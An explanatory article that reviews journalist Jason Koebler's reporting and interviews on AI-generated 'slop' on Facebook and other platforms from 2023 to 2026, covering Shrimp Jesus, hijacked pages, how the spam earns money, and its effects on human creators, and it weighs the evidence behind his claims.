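# Jason Koebler's interviews in other media explaining AI slop

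## What had Koebler found out about AI images on Facebook?

Jason Koebler, a technology journalist, began reporting in December 2023 on the AI-generated images spreading across Facebook. He co-founded the independent news site 404 Media with Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox. According to his 404 Media biography, he was previously editor-in-chief of Motherboard, Vice's technology site. From 2024, other outlets invited him onto their programmes to explain what he had seen. The best-known example was Shrimp Jesus, a set of pictures that merge Jesus with shrimp or other crustaceans.

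Such pictures are a form of AI slop, which is low-quality AI-generated material that people publish in bulk, usually to get attention or money. Koebler mostly called it "AI spam" in his early articles, but by August 2024 he had used "slop" in a headline.

Most of the AI images reach people through the Facebook feed, the scrolling column of posts that users see when they open the site. The feed once held mainly posts from friends, groups the user had joined and pages, which are public profiles that a business, a band or a hobbyist can run and anyone can follow. Facebook now mixes in recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow. Its software chooses them by estimating how much engagement (likes, comments, shares and viewing time) they will get.

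### Copied carvings and stolen pages

Koebler's first article on the subject, *Facebook Is Being Overrun With Stolen, AI-Generated Images*, appeared in 404 Media in December 2023. It was about a picture of a man kneeling in an outdoor sawmill beside a wooden carving of his dog, captioned "Made it with my own hands". Koebler found the scene dozens of times on dozens of pages, with variations in the man and the dog. Some versions replaced a bulldog with a German Shepherd or moved the man to the other side of the carving. One version had more than a million likes. Another had 1,300 likes and 405 comments, many praising the carver's talent.

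The AI images were based on a real carving of a German Shepherd by Michael Jones, a chainsaw sculptor in Britain, who posted photos and videos of the work that summer, according to PetaPixel's *This Same Bizarre AI Image Keeps Getting Shared on Facebook* (2023). Other people then ran his pictures through an image-to-image generator, an AI tool that produces altered versions of an existing picture. This method suits spammers because the composition has already proved popular and each copy still looks new.

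Some of these pages had large followings because hackers had stolen them from their owners, Koebler reported on 8 January 2024 in 404 Media's *'Dogs Will Pass Away'*. Marley's Mutts, a California dog rescue, had spent 15 years building a page with roughly 750,000 followers, which it used to find homes for dogs. Hackers took over the page in late December and renamed it "Dogs Like Family". Hackers also took a Florida dance studio's page and gave it the same name. A heavy metal concert promoter's page became "Life Nature", which posted AI-generated images of carvings, cakes and ice sculptures.

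### Shrimp Jesus and the Stanford and Georgetown study

Shrimp Jesus became a joke outside Facebook in March 2024, when people on other platforms shared the pictures and asked what was going on. In *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*, published by 404 Media on 19 March, Koebler wrote that hundreds of pages were posting AI images dozens of times a day, and that Facebook was recommending the ones that drew a reaction, so the pictures grew more outlandish. Some pages that had seemed to exist only to gain followers had since begun linking to ad-covered websites, cheap products or scams.

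For that article he drew on a draft study by Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The published version, DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, covers 125 pages, each of which had posted at least 50 AI-generated images. (The March draft by DiResta and Goldstein covered 120, which is why Koebler's articles give slightly lower figures.)

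The two researchers used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, to look for identical captions on multiple pages. Each page they found led them to others that shared its posts or administrators. They also followed leads from their own feeds and from Facebook users who hunt for AI images. They judged by eye whether pictures were synthetic, looking for extra hands, merged fingers and long runs of images in one generator's typical style.

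Houses and cabins were the most common theme, on 43 pages, followed by children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). The median page had 81,000 followers. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, drew 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments. An AI-generated image of a kitchen got 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, making it one of Facebook's 20 most viewed posts that quarter.

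Recommended posts help to explain such numbers. DiResta and Goldstein used Meta's quarterly reports to show that posts from unconnected sources rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in spring 2024 that recommendations supplied about 30% of posts in the feed. The researchers suspected that AI images owed their reach to this shift, but they could not measure it because outsiders cannot see how Facebook ranks posts.

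DiResta and Goldstein sorted pages into three categories but did not publish how many fell into each. The study therefore gives no figure for the share that were scams or spam, although people often describe it as a study of scammers. "Spam" pages posted low-effort material at high frequency and either lured people to outside websites or had suspicious follower growth. "Scam" pages had deceived followers about who controlled them, falsely claimed an identity or sold fake products. "Other creator" pages posted unlabelled AI images in bulk with no clear sign of manipulation.

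Goldstein told NPR in Michigan Public's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why* (2024) that many pages had no clear financial motive. Some might be building an audience for a later fraud, but he suspected that many were "simply creators who realized it was a useful tactic for getting audience engagement". The researchers' summary for The Conversation also lists creators "innocuously looking to grow their followings" alongside the scammers and spammers. The subheading of Koebler's March article, by contrast, places Shrimp Jesus and similar pages within "spam and scam campaigns", which has been shown for only some of the pages.

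The search was also more likely to find careless operators, who reused captions and left six-fingered hands in their pictures, and it found mostly English captions. DiResta and Goldstein did not interview any page owners. Their study is not a fully independent check on Koebler's reporting, because they cite his articles and examined pages he had found. One of these was Life Nature, which gained 328,900 followers in one week after the hackers renamed it. That jump strongly suggests the page had fake followers, but a single page is weak evidence about Facebook as a whole.

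### Who was commenting

By May 2024 Koebler had turned his attention to the audience for these images. In an article for 404 Media, he proposed the name "zombie internet" for a platform where bots, people and hijacked accounts mix and are hard to tell apart. He disagreed with the many people online who were citing Shrimp Jesus as proof of the dead internet theory, the idea that most online activity is now bots interacting with bots.

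Koebler divided the images into two kinds. He argued that the "realistic" ones fooled real people. His example was an altered photograph of an unfinished wooden deck, under which commenters argued about whether the centre joist was necessary and whether the structure was safe. The commenters had profiles with family photos, birthday parties and funerals, and many said they were carpenters or contractors. The "bizarre" images, such as Shrimp Jesus, drew "Amen", "Happy birthday" and strings of emojis from accounts with little recent activity of their own. A few accounts seemed to be used by both their owner and a hijacker. One woman wrote her own posts only in Greenlandic, while her account commented on AI images only in English.

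To see what Facebook recommended, Koebler opened two throwaway accounts with no history. On one he liked and commented on AI images, and within hours they dominated the recommendations. Eventually at least 80% of that feed was AI-generated. On the other, six of the first ten posts he saw were AI spam. The first account shows how quickly the feed responds to a user's behaviour. The second result is more troubling because he had not yet liked anything, but ten posts on one new account don't establish what an ordinary user sees.

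He also wrote to about 300 people who had commented on bizarre images, roughly 20 at a time because Facebook kept blocking him from sending more. Four replied. One sent a thumbs-up and then removed it, two wrote a word or two, and the fourth insisted that the account was genuine and then stopped answering questions. Koebler took the silence as a sign that few of the commenters were real, saying he usually gets an answer when he contacts sources on Facebook.

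That inference is weaker than the one about the deck. His usual sources have some reason to talk to a reporter, but these were strangers, and he said most of their profiles gave locations such as Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines and Nigeria. Plenty of real people would ignore an unexpected message from an American journalist. The repeated identical comments he found in some groups are better evidence of automation. Koebler called his conclusions "educated guesses" and said the biggest question he had left unanswered was whether Shrimp Jesus fooled real people.

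### How an image earns money

The question of motive got its fullest answer in August 2024, with 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*. Koebler had followed the trade back to YouTube instructors, Telegram channels and sellers of how-to guides, many of them serving people in India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines. Together with his earlier articles, it gives the path from a picture to a payment:

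1. Someone types a prompt into an image generator, or takes another person's photograph and feeds it to an image-to-image generator. Telegram channels supply ready-made prompts in simple English.
2. The generator produces many variants at almost no cost.
3. The page owner posts them in bulk, by hand from a phone or with automated software, often dozens of times a day and across several pages.
4. People, bots or both react to some of the posts.
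5. Facebook recommends those posts to users who do not follow the page. Anyone who reacts sees more of the same, and the page gains reach and followers.
6. The owner turns that attention into money.

Nobody knows beforehand which picture will become popular, so an owner who posts more has more chances at a hit. Some posts earn a few cents and others hundreds of dollars, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*.

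Page owners can make money at the last step in four ways. The oldest is advertising. The owner puts a link in the first comment to send people to a website crowded with ads that pay per visitor. Other pages sell goods, from cheap dog leashes to carvings and furniture that do not exist. A third way is to build up a page and sell it to someone who wants its followers. Koebler described all three in May to The Big Story (2024), a Canadian podcast. He had seen pages doing the first two, but the resale of pages was partly his theory. The study gives that theory some support, since 50 of the 125 pages had changed their names, but a page may just as well be renamed because it was stolen or because its owner changed plans.

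The fourth source is Facebook itself, whose creator bonus programme paid selected account holders according to how their posts performed. The programme was invitation-only, and Meta was "expanding significantly" the number of participants, as Engadget's *Meta is expanding its bonus program that pays creators for Facebook posts* reported. This is relevant to the pages that had puzzled Goldstein, because a page in the programme can earn money without linking to another site or selling anything. A researcher looking at it from outside would see only someone gathering an audience.

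Meta has since merged the bonus into a broader scheme that pays for photos and text posts as well as video, Fortune (2025) reported. Cinque (2026) writes in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* that the scheme was still invitation-only in August 2026 and paid creators nearly US$3 billion in 2025, though Meta does not disclose how it calculates individual payments. The larger recent change came on 2 December 2026, when Facebook began limiting the reach of unlabelled, photorealistic AI content, according to Spider's Web's *Mam dość papki na Facebooku. Meta wreszcie ucina zasięgi* (2026).

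It is harder to establish how much Facebook pays for an image. Koebler's article opens with Gyan Abhishek, a YouTube instructor who teaches in Hindi, pointing at an AI-generated picture of a starving man covered in insects. It had collected 700 likes in two to four hours, and Abhishek told viewers that its owner "must have earned $100". He also said that Facebook pays $100 per 1,000 likes, but at that rate 700 likes would bring in only $70. A flat rate per like is also hard to reconcile with his advice to seek American viewers because their traffic pays more. He was guessing at a stranger's income in a video meant to attract pupils, so the $100 is best read as a sales pitch, though its order of magnitude is plausible. There is firmer evidence from a spammer who displayed his earnings page on a podcast. It showed $431 for one picture of a train made of leaves, and his interviewer remarked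 that people do not earn that much in a month.

Koebler tried the business himself. He bought guides and FewFeed, a program for automating Facebook activity, and ran a page with prompts from YouTube tutorials, including one for an elderly woman celebrating her 104th birthday with her family and Jesus. The programmer Simon Willison, who had paid to read Koebler's full article, wrote in his blog post *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (2024) that the page was unsuccessful. Yet in his article of the same title, Koebler wrote that he knew the spammers' methods work because he had used them to "flood Facebook with AI slop". Both can be true if "work" refers to making and posting the images, which one person with bought software can evidently do. For evidence that the images make money, Koebler had to rely on what the spammers and their teachers showed him.

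## How did Koebler explain Shrimp Jesus to audiences in 2024?

Koebler explained Shrimp Jesus on several podcasts before he reported, in August 2024, that Facebook was paying page owners. He spoke to The Big Story, a Canadian daily news podcast, on 24 May. In July he was the guest on *Facebook Is the Zombie Internet*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry. He then had a shorter conversation on Sixteenth Minute's *minisode* (2024), on 9 July.

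### Describing a picture listeners could not see

Jordan Heath-Rawlings, the host of The Big Story, assumed that many of his listeners had left Facebook. He had not been on it in quite a while himself, and his programme could not post there because Facebook blocks news in Canada. So he asked Koebler to explain the dead internet theory and describe both a current Facebook feed and Shrimp Jesus. Koebler described the white, long-haired Jesus in sandals familiar from paintings, "but his arms are made of shrimps", and said he was levitating underwater. He said there were many variations, and that the same feeds were full of AI-generated images of sand sculptures, log cabins and children holding misspelled birthday cakes.

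Paris Marx, the host of Tech Won't Save Us, had read Koebler's articles and never asked him to describe the picture. Koebler remarked that people had "probably seen shrimp Jesus" by then. Marx asked whether anyone had started a joke religion around it, as people once did with the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Koebler had seen jokes but nothing on that scale, which he thought was a pity. Much of the episode was about Facebook's decline. Koebler compared the site to a dead mall, where a few people still go for specific things and feel lucky to get out without falling for a scam.

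He also gave Marx a short history of the pictures. The early ones showed plausible cabins and landscapes. Later ones showed African children who had supposedly built cars from plastic bottles, and American soldiers posing with women who sometimes had three arms. Jesus appeared in all of these genres and kept appearing after they faded. By July Koebler was seeing fake science, including a picture of 17 blurry people pulling an enormous "whale" out of the ground.

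Koebler thought Shrimp Jesus spread across countries because people could understand it whatever language they spoke. Facebook was now showing people in Ohio or Arkansas pictures by strangers in Brazil or Thailand, which should favour images over text. The idea is plausible, but he had no figures comparing the two.

### The fake deck

On both programmes Koebler repeated the argument of his May article, that realistic AI pictures fool real people while bizarre ones draw mostly bots or hijacked accounts. Facebook's software counts all this activity as popularity, so it shows real people material that bots have promoted, and some of those people react to it too.

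Koebler explained why he called this a "zombie internet" and not a dead one by telling both hosts about the wooden deck whose safety Facebook users had debated. He told Marx that the image-to-image generator had added some posts and supports to the original photograph and removed others. "The deck is not real!" he said. Real people were giving up their time "talking to no one about nothing", whereas bots arguing with bots would have wasted nobody's time.

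Koebler slightly exaggerated the deck picture's popularity when he told Marx that it was "massively viral". 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Spam Isn’t the ‘Dead Internet’*, the article on which he based both interviews, reported that the picture had 1,800 likes, 713 comments and 84 shares, whereas one version of the dog carving had more than a million likes. Koebler had chosen the picture at random from one of thousands of similar pages. That helps his case, because an ordinary post is better evidence of what everyday Facebook is like than a rare hit would be.

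The deck was based on a real one. The original photograph had been on a website called Front Porch Ideas and More since 2013, so some of the carpentry advice may have suited the real deck. At least one commenter also noticed that AI was involved, and found it "scary" that so many people were taking the time to pick the image apart.

More seriously, Koebler did not show that bots had promoted this picture. The bots he found were commenting on the bizarre images. With Marx, he moved straight from the argument over the deck to accounts that post "amen" in bulk, which makes it sound as though those accounts had commented on the deck too. The deck is good evidence that people waste effort on AI images, but Facebook may have recommended it simply because carpenters were arguing about it.

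Koebler called the recommendation software a "black box" and could only guess at how it works. He suspected that it demotes pictures that people have already posted many times, so a spammer's stolen photograph of a dog would soon stop spreading. Thousands of slightly different AI versions might each count as new.

Koebler relied on Zuckerberg's figure of about 30% for the scale of recommendation, which had become "something like a third" by July. The figure covers all recommended posts, so it doesn't show how many were AI images.

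He also told Marx that Facebook had started adding recommended posts "sometime last year", meaning 2023. That is too late, since the Meta reports used by DiResta and Goldstein show such posts in the feed by 2021, well before the AI spam arrived. Koebler's article quotes Zuckerberg describing a doubling in recommended posts over a couple of years.

### Telling people from bots

Koebler told Heath-Rawlings that he had spent many hours reading profiles to judge which accounts belonged to real people. He looked for people who answered one another and mentioned weddings or funerals, sometimes to others with the same surname. The accounts he took for bots often left the same short comment on image after image.

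This method is better at finding people than at finding bots. A spammer has little reason to invent both a family funeral and an opinion about joists. But a believer might well write "Amen" under a picture of Jesus, and someone who writes it under 50 pictures could be a devout or bored person rather than a bot. Casey Morris, a lawyer who spoke to NPR in May, had seen thousands of such comments, including birthday wishes and religious remarks, and thought they came from people who seemed to believe the pictures were real. Koebler saw similar comments and thought most came from bots.

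The identical comments are stronger evidence, but they came from Facebook groups, and Koebler noted in his article that most of the AI spam was on pages. Facebook let him look up everything a user had written in a group but not everything the user had written on a page, so he could check for repetition only in groups.

Koebler also suggested to Marx that some accounts had been hijacked, perhaps without their owners knowing. He described profiles with convincing family photographs whose owners had apparently also commented "amen" on "900 AI generated images". But the owners may have written those comments themselves. Koebler's article had a better example, an account that posted in Greek but commented on AI images only in Spanish. Hijacking was still his theory in that case, and no owner had confirmed it.

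On Sixteenth Minute, Koebler told the host, Jamie Loftus, about a group he had left out of the other two interviews, people who know a picture is AI and react to it because it is weird. A few had gone back to Facebook after hearing about the strange images there, and a single click could fill their feeds with more. In May, Koebler had told Heath-Rawlings that "almost all" of the activity around Shrimp Jesus seemed to come from bots or hijacked accounts, which is less likely if there are many of these curious users.

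### The money, before and after August

Every host asked who profited. In May and July, Koebler still said the money came from advertising, product sales and page sales. He told Heath-Rawlings that the question had been "driving me crazy", because the first pages he watched linked to nothing and sold nothing. Then someone, he thought a member of a Facebook group that tracks AI images, found a page with a link in its comments. The link led to a site of nonsense text with 30 or 40 advertisements.

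That did not explain the pages without links. He guessed that their owners would later sell them or use them for one of the other schemes. In his August report, he gave a simpler reason for these pages, the creator bonus programme.

In July, Marx asked whether Facebook felt it was making money from the images. Koebler replied that recommended posts gave heavy users more to look at, and he suspected that this kept them on the site. He did not yet know that Facebook was also paying for the spam.

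Koebler told Marx that he did not know how lucrative the business was, but reasoned that it had to be working because he was seeing so much of it. Volume is poor evidence of profit when pictures cost almost nothing to make, since a thousand beginners who never earn a cent could also fill a feed. He was more careful with Loftus, saying that people in countries with a lower cost of living probably were not making "tons of money" but must be making enough to keep going.

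Koebler also had a theory about why so much of the spam came from developing countries. Facebook once ran a programme called Free Basics, which gave people there free mobile data for Facebook but not for the rest of the internet. He argued that users with nowhere else to go online learned every feature of the site. Years earlier, he had reported on people in Angola who used free access to Wikipedia and Facebook to share pirated films. He thought similar ingenuity might be behind the spam, but conceded that nobody could say how much of it this explained.

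The interviews changed subject after the August report came out. Ten Thousand Posts' *The Big Slop* (2024), released on 27 August, was about the Indian YouTube instructors who teach people to make AI images. The show's producers wrote that Koebler explained that the trade was "much more calculated and structured than we would otherwise think". They also wrote that Meta uses Indian creators to test and train its AI. This is a much bigger claim than the one about payments, and their episode description gives no evidence for it.

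A week later, the podcast The Worst of All Possible Worlds released a 43-minute interview, *Jason Koebler on the origins of Shrimp Jesus* (2024). According to the published summary, he had worked out the previous month where the images were coming from. Only a description is available for each of these two episodes, so the wording is the producers' and may differ from Koebler's.

### Had Meta stopped caring?

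Koebler was harshest about Meta, telling Marx "I don't think that they care" about spam, scams and AI content. He believed the company would still remove child sexual abuse material and other plainly illegal posts, but was otherwise seeing what it could get away with. Marx (2024) likewise wrote in *Facebook Is the Zombie Internet*, The Nation's notice for the 4 July episode, that the platform "seems to have given up trying to stop it".

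Koebler had once been more sympathetic to Facebook. In 2018 Motherboard published some of Facebook's confidential rules for moderators, and the company responded by inviting him to its Menlo Park headquarters for two days of on-the-record meetings with executives and moderation staff. He arrived "extremely skeptical" and left thinking that moderation was very hard and that the company was trying. About two billion people were posting in many languages, and some were always looking for ways around the rules. In Myanmar, he said, Facebook had let people post in Burmese when its automated systems could not read the script.

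By 2024 Koebler could type "Taylor Swift" into Facebook and find pornography within seconds. Someone had hidden files containing pornography and malware in a Facebook event named with a random string of characters, then shared the event to a Taylor Swift fan page. Koebler blamed the change partly on Elon Musk, who fired moderators after buying Twitter. Many of the advertisers who left Twitter later returned, and Koebler argued that Meta now only had to look safer than Twitter. He said that academics and former Facebook employees supported this view, but did not name them on the programme.

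In May, a Meta spokesperson had told NPR in a statement, "We work to reduce the spread of content that is spammy or sensational," adding that users have controls over what they see. The company was also planning to label images made with some of the leading AI tools. Koebler told Heath-Rawlings that, so far, he had seen only a voluntary label that uploaders could apply.

Neither side produced figures, and Meta did not tell NPR how many posts it had removed or held back. Koebler could show that a lot of bad material was getting through, but that also happens when a company tries hard and fails, which is roughly what he thought he had seen in 2018. Facebook gave the California dog rescue its page back after he asked about the theft, and it sometimes removed AI images after journalists had written about them, but he saw little sign that it looked for them unprompted. This pattern is more telling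 than the amount of bad material and is reasonable evidence of neglect, although it does not show what Meta's executives cared about.

TRASHFUTURE's *Shrimp Jesus the Redeemer feat. Jason Koebler*, an undated podcast episode for which there is only a description, suggests a motive for letting the images spread. According to its producers, Facebook cannot admit what is causing its crisis because it too "is dumping money into AI". Koebler had ended his May article with a similar point. The conflict of interest is real, but Meta could invest in AI and still remove spam, so the conflict does not prove that the company chose to let the images spread.

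### Advice, and real pictures that people took for fakes

Heath-Rawlings finished by asking what people like his mother could do. Koebler replied, "I'm still kind of grappling with that myself." He recommended learning what AI images look like, though he thought this would be difficult for Facebook's ageing users. He also advised going directly to trusted people and news outlets instead of waiting for social media to deliver their work.

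Koebler said it was hard to signal to Facebook that you did not want to see such pictures. In his own experiment, a few likes had filled a new account's feed with AI images, but he did not mention the most practical lesson, that users who want fewer of them should avoid reacting at all, even to complain.

People who learn to spot fakes can also mistake real images for AI. Koebler had asked his Facebook friends to send him AI images from their feeds, and some sent real photos and videos, including videos of art students with their own paintings and a photograph of a stuffed panda on an aeroplane. He told Marx that "probably a third" of the people who responded did this.

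That fraction deserves little weight. Koebler never gave the number of replies and called the exercise "not scientific", and people are likely to find fakes when a journalist asks them to look for some. But the individual mistakes were real, and his explanation for them is convincing. His friends had heard about AI and did not want to look like idiots for falling for it, so they rejected anything that seemed too good. Goldstein had told him for the May article that this loss of confidence worried him more than the success of any single image.

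The suspicion can harm artists. Loftus described some who had to defend their own work after an AI detector rated it as probably synthetic. Koebler did not trust the detectors either, since nobody can see how they reach their answers. He also worried that people would no longer be able to find human work at all. He said an artist who works quickly might get five "bites at the apple", while a generator can take a million.

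Koebler advised artists and writers to show how they work. He and his colleagues at 404 Media had begun telling readers how much time and effort their reporting took, and he thought photographers and painters should do the same. The British chainsaw carver was already making videos that showed logs being carved into dogs. The videos gave suspicious viewers something to check, but they did not stop spammers from copying the dogs.

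## How did the explanation change in 2025 and 2026?

By 2025 Koebler was discussing more than Facebook pictures. In December 2024 he discussed, on Marketplace's *"AI pimping" accounts are exploding on social media* (2024), Instagram accounts that paste AI-generated faces onto real women's bodies. His later interviews dealt mostly with short videos and their effects on people who make things without AI.

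Only the producers' descriptions are available for Koebler's three main guest appearances of 2025, on Tech Won't Save Us, Factually! and What A Day. His own words from that year come from his articles and an NPR interview.

### Slop as a brute force attack

Koebler's main new argument was that AI slop works like a brute force attack, in which a hacker guesses a password by trying one possibility after another. According to 404 Media's *AI Slop Is Breaking the Internet as We Know It* (2025), he discussed the idea with his colleague Samantha Cole and the writer Brian Merchant at the South by Southwest festival in Austin on 10 March 2025.

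He explained it in full a week later in 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*. He compared slop makers to a hacker whose software finds a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on until one works. Slop makers post video after video, see which ones the platform recommends and make more like those. Koebler also compared this to a lottery in which one account can have hundreds or thousands of entries a day. One successful video, which had 362 million views, showed a creature in a shopping mall turning into a spider and then a nightmarish giraffe.

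Conventional creators cannot afford so many failures. Koebler's example was MrBeast, one of YouTube's biggest stars, whose leaked staff handbook tells employees to track how many people click on a video, how long they watch and how much of it they finish. MrBeast's videos cost a lot, so a flop is a serious loss. At the other extreme, a 17-year-old marketer sent Koebler daily emails boasting of making eight to ten YouTube Shorts in under half an hour. The marketer was selling a method, so this claim deserves the same caution as the Indian instructor's claim about the $100 picture.

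An invented example shows why the method can work. Suppose a careful creator spends 50 hours on one video with a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a hit. Someone else spends the same 50 hours generating 1,000 clips, at three minutes each, and each clip has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each clip and n is the number of clips. This is about 63% for the generated clips, compared with 5% for the careful video. If copies of the hit then have a 1 in 100 chance each, 1,000 copies should produce about ten more hits.

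The calculation assumes that every clip gets a separate chance. If the platform recognises a thousand near-identical clips as copies and holds them all back, posting them achieves little more than posting one. The argument therefore depends on Koebler's 2024 guess that recommendation software treats slightly altered copies as new.

The comparison with PINs is also loose. Trying all 10,000 combinations will find the right one, but no number of videos guarantees a hit. Video makers can use view counts to decide what to try next, while a hacker learns almost nothing about the right PIN from a wrong guess.

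An Instagram account called FutureRiderUS shows how this second difference matters in practice. dexdigi's *How to make money off the LA fires* reports that the account's AI videos of a motorcycle in futuristic landscapes usually got 20,000 to 30,000 views. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, it copied a popular fake video of a burning sign and got a million views. Its next video, of firefighters rescuing baby animals, got 23 million. The account found its audience by copying what was already popular, with far fewer than a thousand attempts.

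Koebler went too far when he wrote that the intended audience for slop is algorithms, "not human beings". Those algorithms recommend what gets a reaction, and many of the 23 million views presumably came from people who like baby animals.

### Making a living from brainrot

Koebler returned to Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us on 1 May 2025. In *How Brain-Rot AI Is Upending the Internet*, Marx (2025) described the subject as the economy behind slop and how people are "building businesses on AI-generated images". "Brainrot" is a loose name for absurd, low-quality material made to hold attention. The notes to the episode, *How Brainrot AI is Upending the Internet w/ Jason Koebler*, refer listeners to his reporting on how brainrot makes money on Instagram.

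Koebler's explanation of the motive had barely changed since August 2024. He still said that platforms pay for attention, so people make whatever attracts it. He told NPR in *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) that AI was "superpowering spam" and that the whole point was to "win the algorithmic lottery".

NPR also interviewed Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines who makes cartoons about a kitten and its muscular father. In one, the father is stuck up to his neck in slime. Garilao said YouTube advertising earned him $9,000 in May 2025, more than a year's salary in the kind of job he expected after graduating. That month he had added characters from a popular AI meme, including a shark in Nike trainers.

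His earnings support Koebler's explanation of the motive, but his working methods don't fit the brute force argument. He makes only one or two clips a day, thinks up the jokes himself and spends an hour or two on each clip. At that pace, his videos have collected nearly 500 million views. NPR presumably chose him because he had done well, so his income doesn't indicate what most people earn.

Garilao used to mind comments that called his work slop. He now gives them a heart emoji and thanks people for their engagement.

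### Does slop crowd out human work?

Koebler appeared on Factually!, a podcast hosted by the comedian Adam Conover, on 24 September 2025. The main concern, according to the producers' description (Headgum's *Will A.I. Slop Replace the Internet?*), was that slop was "starting to edge out actual human creators". Koebler had told NPR a month earlier that people's ability to find things online had "already started to collapse". He thought it was very hard to stand out when an engagement algorithm decides what anyone sees.

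His best example from that month was a history video that woke him at about three one morning, when its AI-generated narrator glitched and went "FEEEEEEEE". Koebler often falls asleep to YouTube, which had started the video automatically. By the next night his homepage was full of similar channels, with many videos more than three hours long. In 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube*, Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, told him that someone could now do in a day what used to take six months, but that the results were often inaccurate.

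The glitching video had 2.3 million views, though some of the viewers were presumably asleep. Kelly's complaint shows how much cheaper his competitors' work has become, but not that he has lost viewers.

Deezer, a music streaming service that detects fully AI-generated tracks, has better figures on quantity. It received 10,000 such tracks a day in early 2025. By April 2026 it was receiving nearly 75,000 a day, or 44% of all new music, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In July, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put the number at nearly 90,000, more than half of uploads on peak days.

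ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* reported that AI tracks make up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and that as many as 85% of those streams are fraudulent. If the fraud is that high, genuine plays of AI music are between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

However, Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so its figures cannot show what happens on a platform that recommends slop freely. They do show that uploading vast amounts of material is not enough to win an audience, which is consistent with Koebler's view that recommendation is what matters. But listeners might have ignored most of the tracks even if Deezer had recommended them.

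YouTube is a closer test because it does recommend such videos. Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* reported that researchers at Kapwing, a video-editing company, opened a new account and found that 104 of the first 500 videos YouTube showed them were AI slop. That sample is far larger than the ten posts Koebler counted on his untouched Facebook account in 2024, but it still comes from one account with no viewing history. The researchers also estimated that channels showing only slop had collected 63 billion views and earned about $117 million a year. The share of YouTube viewing that went to slop can't be calculated from these figures without YouTube's total.

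Koebler wrote in March 2025, describing his own Instagram feed, that AI was "almost entirely" drowning out human work. The YouTube figure suggests otherwise, since nearly four-fifths of what YouTube showed the new account was not AI slop. Koebler's feed would have contained an unusual amount of slop because he studies it for work, and in 2024 he had shown how quickly a feed fills with AI once someone pays attention to it.

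Human work can still attract large audiences too. In 404 Media's *How AI Is Destroying the Internet* (2026), a live panel with Koebler, Cole and two other journalists, the speakers contrasted a Chinese television maker's AI-generated short films, which got about 30 views each on YouTube, with *Backrooms*, a horror film that relied mainly on physical effects. The panel said *Backrooms* cost $10 million and made at least $80 million in its opening weekend. But a hit film is weak evidence about an unknown photographer's chances on Instagram. Testing the crowding-out claim would require measuring whether human creators' audiences shrank as slop increased, and none of these figures does that.

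### Politics and the platforms' own AI

On 6 October 2025 Koebler was a guest on What A Day, Crooked Media's daily news podcast. The episode covered what AI slop was, why it was so profitable and why it would not go away soon. The episode description mentions the fake wildfire rescues and AI videos shared by President Trump, including one that showed his budget director as the Grim Reaper. It does not include what Koebler said.

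Payment for engagement cannot explain why a president shares a video, since he doesn't need a creator bonus, but it may still explain where some political videos come from. The 404 Media panel discussed Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who was running for mayor of Los Angeles. Supporters made many of the AI videos that promoted him, and he reposted the ones he thought were popular. This lets a campaign benefit from many attempts without making the videos itself.

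Political slop also has viewers who don't fit Koebler's earlier division between real people fooled by AI pictures and bots that react to anything. Dexter Thomas, one of the panellists, had studied the comments under fake videos of the fires and of immigration raids. When someone pointed out that a video was fake, others replied that something like it was surely happening somewhere. Labels would do little for those viewers because they already know the video is AI or don't care.

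Thomas had also contacted the maker of some of the fire videos, who was Russian and had no connection with Los Angeles. As interest in the fires faded, the maker tried a video about a rumoured ceasefire in Gaza. That video did poorly, and the maker went back to posting cute animals.

The platforms' role was also changing. In 2024 Facebook was recommending and paying for pictures that strangers made, often with other companies' tools. By October 2025 Meta had launched Vibes and OpenAI Sora 2, both platforms full of AI videos, according to Vox's *We're in our AI slop era* (2025). 404 Media's *The Final Boss of AI Slop* called Sora 2 a "new AI slop app" and reported that people were already removing the watermarks from its videos.

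Koebler had offered NPR a reason for this in August. He thought the companies saw slop as a temporary annoyance and imagined that within five years AI would generate most online content, in a form people wanted to see. This motive is more specific than the indifference he had described to Marx in 2024, but he was still inferring what the executives thought. YouTube had just clarified at the time that its ban on earning money from repetitive videos covered mass-produced ones, but it was also offering creators AI tools for making backgrounds.

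The companies' own attempts have not gone especially well. In January 2025 Koebler reported that Meta's AI-generated Instagram and Facebook profiles had stopped posting after users "almost universally ignored them" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sora closed after less than six months, and Koebler discussed the closure on 30 March 2026 on Slate's *Hollywood vs. A.I. Slop* (2026), which asked whether OpenAI was adjusting its products or the AI bubble was bursting. Again, only a description is available. OpenAI may have closed Sora for reasons unrelated to demand, but Meta's profiles clearly failed to interest people, whereas Garilao's kitten had nearly 600,000 subscribers.

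### The strain of checking everything

In May 2026 Koebler turned to the effect on readers. 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain* begins with the friends who had sent him real pictures they mistook for AI. He wrote that "a handful" of people had answered his request, so the "third" he had mentioned to Marx may have been only two or three people.

By 2026 he was doing the same kind of checking himself. While listening to a tax podcast he had followed for years, he noticed one phrase after another that sounded like AI, began to wonder whether the host had used it for her research too, and turned the podcast off. On a Baltimore Orioles fan forum he had read for decades, someone gave an absurdly long recovery time for an injured player and then admitted the figure came from AI.

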